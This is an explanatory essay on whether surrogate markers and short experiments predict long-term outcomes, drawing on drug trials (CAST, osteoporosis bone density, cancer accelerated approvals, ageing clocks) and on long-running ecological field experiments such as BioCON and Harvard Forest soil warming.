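The equation means that once a doctor knows how a patient's marker has changed, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about risk. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the marker. The inequality requires only that the marker predict the outcome, which is all a correlation establishes. Prentice also excludes treatments that shift the marker in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

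His main example is breast cancer screening, where the marker is a diagnosis of advanced cancer and the outcome is death from breast cancer. The figures below are invented, but they show how the equation can fail. In both screening columns, a quarter fewer women have advanced cancer.

| | No screening | Screening, equation holds | Screening, equation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with advanced cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
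| Their yearly death rate | 5% | 5% | 6.67% |
| Yearly death rate of other women | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Deaths a year per 100,000 women | 296 | 272 | 297 |

In the last column, screening catches slow-growing tumours early and misses the fast ones. Fewer women have advanced cancer, but those who do are more likely to die of it, so the number of deaths hardly changes. An advanced diagnosis strongly predicts death in all three columns.

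Prentice points out that "advanced" must be defined broadly enough that the cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrowly enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had screening.

A marker may also work for one treatment and fail for another. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The amount people smoke could be a useful marker in a trial of anti-smoking education, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill that protects smokers' lungs.

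Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many markers would pass. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group improved its blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. He suggested that the benefit may come long after a risk factor changes, and may never fully make up for the earlier damage. If so, the marker responds within months, but the outcome takes years to respond.

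### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial can rarely confirm Prentice's equation, because it would need enough deaths to show that the treatment makes no difference among patients with the same marker level. Statisticians now mainly compare many trials. They plot each trial's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome, fit a line through the points, and calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the marker is no help in predicting a drug's effect on survival, to 1, where researchers could read that effect from the drug's effect on the marker.

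*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a marker that predicts how patients will fare but does not reliably predict how well treatments work. When women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, some have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation. These women later relapse or die at 0.44 times the rate of the others. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance barely predicted its effect on relapse or death (R² 0.03, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.25).

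This can happen because women with less dangerous cancers are more likely both to clear the tumour and to survive, whatever drug they take. A drug can also harm patients in ways unrelated to the tumour. Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason is that doctors act on the marker, and may give stronger treatment after surgery to women whose tumours did not clear. If that treatment works, it helps more women in the group that had the worse drug, and the difference in survival shrinks or disappears.

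Recurrence has been a better surrogate in women who take drugs after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the R² between a treatment's effect on recurrence or death and its effect on death alone was 0.85. It took about 6 years for 20% of the women to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so a trial using the surrogate could report about seven years earlier. Some of the correlation is expected, because a death counts as an event in both measures.

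Most surrogates in cancer trials are less reliable. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which treatment effects on the surrogate had a low correlation with treatment effects on survival for 52% of surrogates, and a high correlation for only 23%.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

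In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, before anyone had tested whether they saved these patients' lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, explains that the participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed that patient's extra beats. By this marker, the drugs had therefore worked in everyone assigned to take them.

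Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports deaths after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for every 21 people treated. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

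The researchers could not explain the deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so a short trial that measured only milder harms would have given no warning. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

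Relying on the marker would have saved little time in this case. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide groups less than two years after enrollment began, because the harm was large and came early. A drug that slightly raised the death rate after several years would have been much harder to detect.

The 2026 review argues that doctors have since applied the CAST result too widely by avoiding flecainide in people with kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study. Evidence that a marker is misleading is also specific to the patients and treatments that researchers tested.

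### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Regulators once accepted bone density in place of fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs, but lost confidence in it in the 1990s. The Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* traces this mainly to fluoride, which changes the mineral in bone, making the bone denser but more brittle. In a trial of 202 women published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% over four years. The women who took it had no fewer spinal fractures than those on placebo, and three times as many fractures elsewhere. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that a new drug prevented fractures.

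In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to win back approval for bone density as a marker. Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it, so the group needed each patient's records from the old trials rather than new patients. Some of these records had changed owners as companies merged or sold drugs. The group took about five years to collect and analyse the data, and spent the next seven going through the FDA's qualification procedure. It had about $2 million, including a grant from the National Dairy Council. By the end, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, it had data from 52 trials and more than 160,000 patients.

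Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, report the trial-level test for placebo-controlled drug trials. Using the change in hip density after 24 months, they found an R² of 0.73 for spinal fractures across 14 trials and 0.71 for fractures that patients noticed across 15 trials. The margins of error are wide, from about 0.3 to 0.84, because there were so few trials. Using the change after only 12 months, the values fell to 0.59 and 0.46, so a shorter measurement would also be less reliable.

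They also calculated a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the marker from which researchers can predict a significant effect on the outcome. If hip density rises by at least 1.43 percentage points more on the drug than on placebo, researchers can expect a significant reduction in spinal fractures. For fractures that patients notice, the threshold is 2.04 points. Passing either threshold does not show how large the reduction will be. The Auckland researchers, for example, could not have used it to predict that zoledronate would prevent far more fractures after the third year than before it.

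#### What the marker saves

The FDA qualified only the 24-month change in hip density as a marker, so using it shortens follow-up by at most three years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a whole trial would take less than 18 months, but measuring that change alone takes 24 months.

The larger saving is in the number of patients. The Institute for Progress expects trials to need 500 to 1,000 people, instead of the 10,000 or more that fracture trials usually need, and to cost less than $100 million. Smaller trials could also take less time to recruit. At VESALIUS-CV's recruitment rate, finding 12,000 people takes more than two years and finding 1,000 takes less than three months. But a company running a small trial would probably also use fewer hospitals, and with a twelfth as many, finding 1,000 people would take as long as finding 12,000.

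A small, short trial is much worse at detecting harm than a large, long one. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib prevented fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. If a drug raises this risk by a third, a trial must record about 500 strokes to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase, according to Schoenfeld's formula. If 0.5% of untreated women have a stroke each year, a two-year trial of 1,000 women would record about 12. Bone density correctly predicted that odanacatib would prevent fractures, but a trial that relied on it could have led to approval before anyone noticed the increase in strokes.

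### The long trials behind a short one

SABRE could validate bone density as a marker without a new experiment only because companies had already run dozens of trials that lasted until enough bones broke. Researchers also need trials of treatments that differed in how well they worked, including some that barely worked, because otherwise the points on the plot lie too close together to show a trend. The Institute for Progress thinks validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the present system, since researchers would have to run the trials as well as collect their data.

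A marker that has been validated for some treatments may not work for another. Blood pressure has some of the best evidence of any surrogate marker, including an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. But Manyara and colleagues say researchers need more evidence before relying on it for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys. The drugs may have prevented strokes partly through effects that the procedure lacks.

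Vilaca and colleagues conclude that bone density works as a marker regardless of how a drug acts, but their evidence for this is limited. Only 2 of the 14 trials of spinal fractures tested drugs outside the usual class, which slows the breakdown of bone, so removing those trials could hardly have changed the result. The positions of unusual drugs on the plot are more informative. Romosozumab, which also builds new bone, raised hip density by about 6 percentage points more than placebo in a year, far more than most drugs, and its reduction in fractures was within the predicted range. Odanacatib, which acts in another way, also fell on or near the trend line.

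Fluoride would have been a harder test. In the 1990 trial, it raised density at the top of the thigh bone, part of the hip, by about 12%. This is well above the SABRE thresholds, so a trial based on density would probably have passed it even though it made bones more brittle. The Institute for Progress replies that companies now have to show in animals that denser bone is also stronger, and that fluoride would have failed this requirement. That is a reasonable safeguard against similar drugs, but Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, thinks a drug with a truly new mechanism may still need additional evidence, particularly if it prevents fractures in ways that hip density does not capture.

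Changes in medical care can also make an established surrogate less reliable. In advanced bowel cancer, researchers often measure how long patients live before the disease gets worse. Buyse and colleagues report that the trial-level R² between this measure and survival was 0.98 in ten older trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Patients in the older trials had few treatment options once their cancer progressed. As more drugs became available, survival depended increasingly on which treatments patients received after progression. Researchers who keep using such a marker therefore have to keep collecting survival data.

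### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The marker need not be a validated surrogate, but the company must run a confirmatory trial after approval. Tumour clearance in breast cancer qualifies, despite its R² of 0.03. Patients can get the drug years earlier than if approval had to wait for the outcome.

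Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counted each use of a drug separately, since one drug can treat several cancers. All 46 uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 had more than five years of follow-up. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival or a better quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting for a decision.

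At least nine uses therefore received regular approval without showing that patients lived longer or better. The team also examined all 48 conversions of approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on survival and 28 on another surrogate, usually the time until the cancer got worse. It converted one despite a negative trial. Cliff, in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), says the FDA gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it then becomes harder to make a company finish further trials or withdraw the drug.

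The other 26 uses, or 57%, may still help patients. Seven had no results yet. Trials of the remaining 19 did not show a benefit, but many trials record too few deaths to rule out a worthwhile one. If a drug lowers the death rate by 20% and its trial records 200 deaths, the trial has only about a 35% chance of reaching statistical significance. If that trial measured a 10% reduction, the result would be compatible with anything from about a 32% reduction to a 19% increase. Patients in the control group may also switch to the drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes a real difference in survival harder to detect.

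The 43% could be too generous as well. AACR notes that a statistically significant improvement may be too small to matter to patients.

The FDA is extending the same approach to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), recommends how companies can seek accelerated approval by counting patients in whom sensitive tests find no cancer cells in the bone marrow. Buyse and colleagues had warned that markers of this kind are especially vulnerable to changes in treatment. Doctors can repeat the test many times and may change a patient's drugs whenever cancer cells reappear.

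Early endpoints also influence where companies invest. Teslo cites a study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. About 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The two groups differ in other ways, but the researchers attributed the funding gap to how soon companies could bring a drug to market.

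### Late-stage cancer as a marker for cancer deaths

In 2026 researchers reported on the NHS-Galleri trial, which used a marker like the one in Prentice's screening example. The trial tested Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once. About 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave three blood samples, a year apart, and the researchers tested the samples from half of them. The most important outcome is whether testing reduces deaths from cancer, but the European prostate trial took more than nine years to give a clear answer about deaths. The NHS-Galleri researchers instead counted cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when the disease has usually spread beyond the place where it started.

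LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the test did not reduce these diagnoses. The screened group had 1.03 times as many across 12 types of cancer, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.14. Unlike many of the cancer drug trials, this one was large enough to rule out a sizeable benefit on its chosen measure. The data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 8%.

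NHS-Galleri reports that stage IV cancers alone fell by more than 20%, and describes this as a secondary goal that the researchers had set in advance. If stage IV fell and the total did not, stage III must have risen. Had the two stages been equally common without the test, a 20% fall in stage IV would mean a rise of about 26% in stage III. Some of the stage III patients may have had their cancer caught before it reached distant organs, and they could live much longer as a result. Others may have had a cancer that doctors would otherwise have found later at the same stage, and only learned of it sooner.

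An earlier British trial of ovarian cancer screening, which followed more than 200,000 women, is a reason for caution. One screening method reduced stage IV diagnoses by about 24%, but after a median of 16 years, the women screened that way were no less likely to have died of ovarian cancer. Galleri covers other cancers, some with better treatments, so its results may differ, but the fall in stage IV diagnoses cannot yet stand in for a fall in deaths.

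### Building a clock for ageing

For most diseases, at least some trials have measured both a marker and an outcome. Almost no trials of drugs against ageing have done so in people. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because showing an effect on deaths would mean following many people for decades. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives bone density as an example of a valid surrogate. The markers ageing researchers discuss most are *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate a person's age or health from chemical tags on DNA.

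The tags are methyl groups, and cells add or remove them at particular sites as people grow older. To build a clock, researchers take samples from people of known age and measure, at each of many thousands of sites, what fraction of the DNA copies carries a tag. They then fit an equation:

Predicted age = constant + (weight 1 × fraction at site 1) + (weight 2 × fraction at site 2) + …

With more sites than people, an ordinary fit would include chance patterns. The usual method, elastic net, adds a penalty for large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then test the equation on samples not used to fit it. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock used about 8,000 samples from 51 tissues and cell types and kept 353 sites, with a median error of 3.6 years.

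A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for testing drugs, since it would give the same reading for a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one. Later clocks therefore predict something closer to health. Researchers trained PhenoAge on a score built from blood tests that predict death, and GrimAge on the time until people died. For DunedinPACE, researchers followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They measured how 19 signs of organ function changed over 20 years, then looked for tags that predict how fast a person has been declining. The finished clock needs only one blood sample, but researchers could not have built it without those 20 years of measurements.

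#### One diet and several clocks

In CALERIE, a trial of eating less, the measured effect on ageing depended on the choice of clock. Researchers assigned 220 healthy adults without obesity either to eat 25% fewer calories for two years or to eat as usual. Those on the diet cut their calories by about 12% on average. In 2023 another team analysed stored blood from the trial. The diet slowed ageing by 2% to 3% as measured by the DunedinPACE clock, but the PhenoAge and GrimAge clocks showed no significant change.

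The results may be compatible, because DunedinPACE estimates the current speed of ageing and the other two estimate how much ageing has built up. Ageing 3% more slowly for two years would leave a person only about three weeks younger, far too little for clocks with errors of several years to detect in so few people. It is also possible that the diet changed something DunedinPACE measures that has little to do with how long people live.

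CALERIE cannot show whether slowing the clock with a diet prevents deaths. The team noted that in other studies, people whose pace is slower by a similar amount have a 10% to 15% lower risk of death. That is a correlation between people, like the better survival of women whose tumours cleared, so the slower pace may not be the cause. By Schoenfeld's formula, detecting a 13% reduction would take about 2,200 deaths, ten times the number of people in the trial.

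### A trial of ageing itself

The planned TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would track disease and death instead of relying on an ageing clock. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that by itself did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice in the ITP. The trial would give it or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes, at 14 centres in the United States, for about six years. The main outcome is the time until a participant dies or develops one of several diseases of old age, such as a heart attack, stroke, cancer or dementia.

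Counting several diseases together makes the trial feasible. If metformin lowered the combined risk by 20%, the researchers would again need 844 events, or a first event in 28% of participants. They would reach that number in six years if about 6% of untreated participants had a first event each year. Counting only deaths, at 2% a year, would take about 18 years. However, a drug that prevented only heart disease could succeed in the trial without slowing ageing.

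TAME's organisers discussed the trial's design with the FDA in 2015. Ten years later they were still trying to raise the money and had not started the main trial. Metformin is out of patent, so no company stands to earn much from a positive result. The delay also holds back the search for markers, because researchers could use blood samples from TAME to check ageing clocks against diseases and deaths. Even with those samples, TAME would add only one point to the trial-level plot, because it tests only one drug.

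### Markers that a drug can game

Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for longer lives may be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging", because they would allow quick rounds of experiments and trials. He is referring to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. An aging clock might work well in people who never tried to change it, but fail once companies design drugs to turn it back.

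Different types of white blood cell from the same person can differ by 15 to 20 years on an epigenetic clock, so a drug that happened to change the mix of cells could make its user look years younger without rejuvenating any cells. The opposite error could occur with metformin, which raises levels of the protein GDF15. People with high GDF15 tend to die sooner, so a trial that relied on this protein would count metformin as harmful even if it helped.

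Searching through many drugs makes the problem worse. Suppose that each drug's effect on a clock is the sum of a real effect on health and an unrelated effect on the clock alone, and that both vary independently along bell curves centred on zero. For the drug with the best reading, the expected share of the effect that is real is:

Real share = variance of health effects ÷ (variance of health effects + variance of clock-only effects)

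If the two kinds of effect have equal variance, half of the winner's apparent benefit is real. Suppose an AI designs molecules specifically to move the clock, and the standard deviation of the clock-only effects doubles. Their variance quadruples, and only a fifth of the apparent benefit is real. The fraction on the right is also the R² of the trial-level test, so a clock that researchers had validated on older drugs could lose most of its value because drug designers started targeting it.

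Researchers could make this harder by withholding a second clock from the designers and using it only to check the drugs that did best on the first. That would expose a drug that did well only because of a quirk in the first clock. But if both clocks use blood and respond to the same change in the mix of cells, the drug would pass both, and researchers would discover the error only when they counted diseases and deaths.

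## Do short field experiments predict long ones?

Ecologists rarely have anything like a blood test, but they often measure how a treatment has changed a plot after three or four years and assume that the change shows what the treatment will do over decades. In *How long do population level field experiments need to be?*, Cusser, Helms and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on records from the Long Term Ecological Research network, the programme that supports Konza and Cedar Creek. They searched 6,957 datasets for press experiments with counts of a plant or animal on treated and untreated plots in at least ten different years. This left 100 series from 28 studies at 12 sites.

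### Cutting long records into short ones

For each year of a series, Cusser and colleagues calculated the size of the treatment's effect:

Effect size = (average population on treated plots − average on control plots) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They then cut the series into every possible window of three or more consecutive years. A ten-year series contains 36 windows, from eight of three years to one of all ten. They fitted a straight line through the effect sizes in each window and noted whether it sloped significantly up or down. Each window represents a study that someone could have run in those years and published.

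They treated the line fitted to each full series as the true answer. The effect grew or shrank significantly over the full period in 24 series and did not in 76. A series with a long-term trend became consistent at the window length where every window had a significant slope in the same direction as the full series. If there was no long-term trend, the series became consistent at the length where no window had a significant slope.

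The series took 9.66 years on average to reach a consistent answer, with a range from 3 to 32. Nearly half (46) needed ten years or more, and four needed more than 20. On average, 11.7% of the trends were spurious, meaning significant but contradicted by the full series. Spurious trends were more common in plants than in animals (15% against 9%), perhaps because long-lived plants can survive a harmful treatment for years and seeds in the soil can replace those that die.

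These figures treat the result of the full series as the true one. A 12-year series cannot show that an experiment needed 20 years, and its effect might have changed direction in year 13. Long windows also agree with the full series partly because they contain most of the same data. Both problems make the time an experiment needs look too short.

Other choices make the required time look too long. Cusser and colleagues left out 22 series in which no window of any length showed a trend. Results for those series were consistent from the shortest window, three years, so including them would lower the average to about 8.5 years and the share needing a decade from 46% to 38%. They report that their results followed similar patterns with and without these series.

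The test is also for a change in the effect over time, which is harder to establish than the effect itself. If fertiliser doubled the amount of grass in the first year and kept it doubled, a three-year study could correctly report the doubling. A line through three points is statistically significant only if they lie almost exactly on it (a correlation above 0.997). Part of the 9.66 years is therefore due to low statistical power, which more plots or better counts could partly improve.

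### A reversal after twelve years

BioCON, a grassland experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, is one of the clearest cases of a misleading early result. Since 1998, ecologists there have blown extra carbon dioxide over some plots, raising its concentration by 180 parts per million.

Most plants use a form of photosynthesis called C3, named after the three-carbon molecule it first produces. Its main enzyme sometimes binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, which wastes some of the carbon the plant has captured. Extra carbon dioxide reduces this waste. C4 grasses, such as big bluestem, already concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, so they should gain little from more of it in the air.

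Short experiments agreed with this theory. One influential review covered grasses that mostly grew in pots for less than a year, and another covered field studies that mostly lasted three years or less. Both found that extra carbon dioxide increased growth two to four times as much in C3 plants as in C4 plants. Reich, Hobbie and colleagues (2018), in *Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2*, say this difference is about as close to accepted fact as ecology gets.

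They followed 88 plots for 20 years, each with either one or four grass species, all C3 or all C4. Half the plots received extra carbon dioxide, and half received extra nitrogen. Every year the team measured the weight of the plants above ground and of the roots in the top 20 centimetres of soil. For the first 12 years, extra carbon dioxide increased the weight of C3 plots by 20% and of C4 plots by 1%, as the theory predicts. Over the next eight years, C3 plots weighed 2% less with the extra gas and C4 plots weighed 24% more. The change was gradual:

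| Years of treatment | Effect of extra carbon dioxide on C3 grasses | Effect on C4 grasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | about +20% | −2% |
| 6–10 | about +20% | about +7% |
| 11–15 | +10% | about +7% |
| 16–20 | −2% | +31% |

A review that pooled more short experiments would only have been more confident about a pattern that did not last on these plots.

#### Nitrogen, soil and weather

Reich and colleagues think soil nitrogen explains part of the reversal. Microbes release nitrogen from dead plant matter in a form that plants can use. Extra carbon dioxide at first sped up this release in C3 plots and later slowed it, while the opposite happened in C4 plots. The change in nitrogen supply accounted for 82% of the variation in the growth response, but this figure rests on only eight points, one for each group of grasses in each of the four five-year periods. The team could not explain why the nitrogen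 supply changed as it did. Leaf photosynthesis showed no corresponding reversal.

Wolf and Ziska argue in *Comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"* that the result does not challenge the theory, which describes what happens when nothing else limits growth. The site has poor, sandy soil. Its C3 grasses grow quickly but need more nutrients, while its C4 grasses start slowly and need less. Wolf and Ziska suggest that, over the years, the C4 grasses would add more dead matter to the soil. The soil would then hold more water and nitrogen, which would let the C4 grasses use the extra carbon dioxide. They add that bulldozers had removed the topsoil before the experiment, so the results reflect disturbed, developing soil.

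In *Response to Comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"*, Reich, Hobbie and colleagues deny that anyone removed the topsoil. Workers had ploughed and fumigated an old field, and much of the world's grassland has also been disturbed. Reich and colleagues accept that the soil could have changed as the critics describe, but say this would support their conclusion that slow changes in soil can outweigh differences in photosynthesis. They also point out that ecologists apply the theory to real fields, where something else almost always limits growth.

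The two sides disagree more about what the theory was supposed to predict than about what happened. Reich and colleagues have the stronger argument for anyone deciding how long to run an experiment, because Wolf and Ziska explained the reversal after it had happened. A researcher who stopped after 12 years would have needed that explanation in advance.

Nie and colleagues proposed that warmer and wetter summers explain much of the reversal. Reich (2018) replied that their analysis used three-year averages and weather records from an airport more than 60 kilometres away. With yearly data from the site itself, rainfall accounted for 16% of the variation in the C4 response, compared with 32% in Nie and colleagues' analysis, and temperature accounted for none. Weather is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the design cannot rule it out because every plot started in 1998, so the fifteenth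 year of treatment was 2012 in all of them. Ecologists could separate the effect of time under treatment from that of the calendar year by starting identical plots in different years.

#### More reversals on the same site

BioCON also includes plots with more species, where extra carbon dioxide at first reduced the loss of species from added nitrogen and later increased it. Reich, Mohanbabu and colleagues (2024), in *High CO2 dampens then amplifies N-induced diversity loss over 24 years*, followed 108 plots that had started with 9 or 16 species. In the first eight years, added nitrogen reduced the number of species by 13% in ordinary air and by 5% with extra carbon dioxide. An earlier report, after ten years, had also found that extra carbon dioxide halved the losses. But in the last eight years of the study, the losses were 7% in ordinary air and 19% with extra carbon dioxide. Nitrogen and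 carbon dioxide together eventually produced so many tall plants that they shaded out the others.

*The effect of diversity on disease reverses from dilution to amplification* describes another reversal, over 22 years, in how the number of plant species affects a rust fungus on big bluestem. By contrast, *Elevated CO2 and N Gradually Weaken the Influence of Diversity* reports that having more species increased plant growth, and that this benefit grew over 25 years under every treatment. An early measurement of this benefit would have shown the right direction but underestimated its size. All these results come from one site, so they cannot show how common reversals are elsewhere.

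### Warming the soil of a forest

Researchers at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts buried heating cables in six plots, each six metres square, in 1991 and have kept the soil about 5°C warmer than its surroundings since, apart from a few interruptions. Six other plots have unpowered cables to control for any damage from digging. The researchers wanted to know whether a warmer climate would make soil release more carbon dioxide and so add to the warming. *Long-term pattern and magnitude of soil carbon feedback to the climate system* (Melillo, Frey and colleagues, 2017) reports four phases over 26 years.

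| Period | Carbon dioxide from heated soil, compared with unheated | Share of the soil carbon lost to warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | Higher | About three-quarters |
| 2001–2007 | Equal or lower | None measurable |
| 2008–2013 | Higher | About a quarter |
| 2014–2016 | Equal or lower | None measurable |

Researchers who stopped after five years would have reported that warming raises emissions by about 25%. Knapp, Smith and colleagues (2012) report in *Past, Present, and Future Roles of Long-Term Experiments in the LTER Network* that the increase was below 5% by the tenth year, and point out that the early result would have exaggerated the effect on the climate. Stopping in year ten or even year 17 would also have been misleading, because the researchers could reasonably have concluded that the losses were over.

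Melillo and colleagues propose that microbes first used up the carbon that was easiest to digest, and that the microbial community then shrank and changed until it could break down tougher material such as lignin, which stiffens wood. During the third phase, enzymes in the heated surface soil had about four times the capacity to break down lignin of those in unheated soil. The evidence for the first step is weaker because nobody had measured how the microbes responded during the first phase.

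The size of the loss is also uncertain. The team estimated that warming removed 17% of the carbon originally in the top 60 centimetres of soil. To get this figure, they used a model based on a single year of root measurements to separate the carbon dioxide released by microbes from that released by roots. Direct measurements showed a 31% loss from the surface layer but no significant change in the 30 centimetres of mineral soil below it.

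In 2017, Melillo and colleagues suspected that the fourth phase was another pause and that the loss of tougher carbon would later resume. Marine Biological Laboratory's *Decades-Long Study Finds 'Stable' Soil Carbon Degrades* reports that in the experiment's fourth decade, researchers observed the breakdown of carbon they had thought resistant to warming. Fertilizer Daily's *Decades-long Harvard Forest experiment finds warming soils may release stable carbon* (2026) dates the study to April 2026. Understanding the microbes had helped the team anticipate what might happen, but they could not say when.

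### Effects that arrive through other species

Some effects are slow because one species has to respond before the next can. Since 1995, ecologists in the Kenya Long-term Exclosure Experiment have fenced different combinations of cattle, wild grazers, elephants and giraffes out of plots of savanna. *Getting better with age* (Riginos, Kimuyu and colleagues, 2024) lists the main benefits of the experiment's first 29 years, including the discovery of effects that take many years to appear.

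The whistling thorn, a small acacia, shows that keeping away the animals that eat a tree can eventually harm it. Ants live in its swollen thorns, drink its nectar and attack animals that try to eat it. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores from an African Savanna* (Palmer, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) reports that after fences had kept out large animals such as giraffes and elephants for ten years, the trees were producing less nectar and fewer swollen thorns. Another ant species, which does not need the nectar, had partly replaced the ants that defend the trees. Trees with the new ants suffered more attacks from wood-boring beetles, grew more slowly and died at twice the rate of trees with the defending ants.

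No single step in this chain had to take ten years, but each had to follow the one before it, as in serial rounds of experiments. A team that measured only the trees during the first few years might have seen nothing wrong.

Delays can also come from a species that was hardly present at the start. Knapp and colleagues describe an Alaskan river to which researchers added phosphorus. Algae on the rocks increased immediately, but moss, which the researchers had not expected, began to spread over the riverbed only after about a decade. It then changed the nutrients in the water and the animals living there.

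### Using places instead of years

Ecologists can compare places that already differ instead of waiting for one place to change, a method called *space-for-time substitution*. For example, they predict what 2°C of warming will do to a forest by looking at forests that are already 2°C warmer. The method takes one field season, but it assumes that a place that warms will come to resemble one that has long been warm.

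In *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change*, Perret, Evans and Sax (2024) tested whether differences between warm and cool places predict how ponderosa pine, a tree of western North America, responds to climate change. Tree rings record how much a tree grew each year, so the researchers could compare growth between warm and cool places, and between warm and cool years at the same place. They used each comparison to predict how the trees had responded to climate change since 1980. The comparison between places predicted the wrong size and direction of response. Trees grow faster in warmer places, but warming slowed their growth. The comparison between years predicted the response well.

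Both patterns can be true because one compares places and the other compares years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trees at a site 1°C warmer add 0.1 millimetres more wood a year, while a year that is 1°C warmer than usual at any given site reduces growth by 0.1 millimetres. With 2°C of warming, the comparison between places would predict a gain of 0.2 millimetres a year, and the comparison between years would predict a loss of 0.2 millimetres. Trees in warm places descend from generations that survived there, and they have the soils and neighbours that go with that climate. A 100-year-old tree cannot acquire these when its site warms.

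Over a much longer period, forests have time to adjust. *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity* (Blois, Williams and colleagues, 2013) tested the method over the past 21,000 years using fossil pollen from eastern North America. Predictions based on differences between places were about 72% as accurate as those based on changes over time. They were poor for the most recent part of the record, when the climate changed little compared with how much it differed between sites.

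Elmendorf, Henry and colleagues (2015) compared warming experiments, repeated surveys and differences between warm and cold places on Arctic and alpine tundra. All three showed that plants suited to warmth become more common in warmer conditions. The effect was nearly the same size in the experiments and the surveys, but larger in the comparison between places. They concluded that differences between places reflect slow processes that have not had time to finish under recent warming. If they are right, such comparisons may predict the tundra's eventual state reasonably well but exaggerate how much it will change in the next few decades.

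The method is easier to defend when researchers know how long ago each place began to change. Around Cedar Creek, farmers abandoned fields at different times over most of the twentieth century. In *Deficits of biodiversity and productivity linger a century after agricultural abandonment*, Isbell, Tilman and colleagues (2019) used these fields to study recovery without waiting decades for it. Even fields abandoned about 90 years earlier had only about three-quarters of the plant diversity of land that had never been ploughed, and about half its productivity. But the oldest fields may have differed from the newer ones when they were abandoned, for instance in how much fertiliser they had received, and no present-day measurement can fully correct for that.

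### Many sites at once

In the Nutrient Network, ecologists at more than 100 grassland sites on six continents apply the same fertilisers and build the same fences. A shared protocol helps because separate studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether the site or the method caused a difference in results. Knapp and colleagues describe an Arizona desert where fencing out small mammals transformed the vegetation, and a New Mexico site where similar fences had made no significant difference after more than a decade. A researcher with only one of these sites could have wrongly generalised its result to other deserts.

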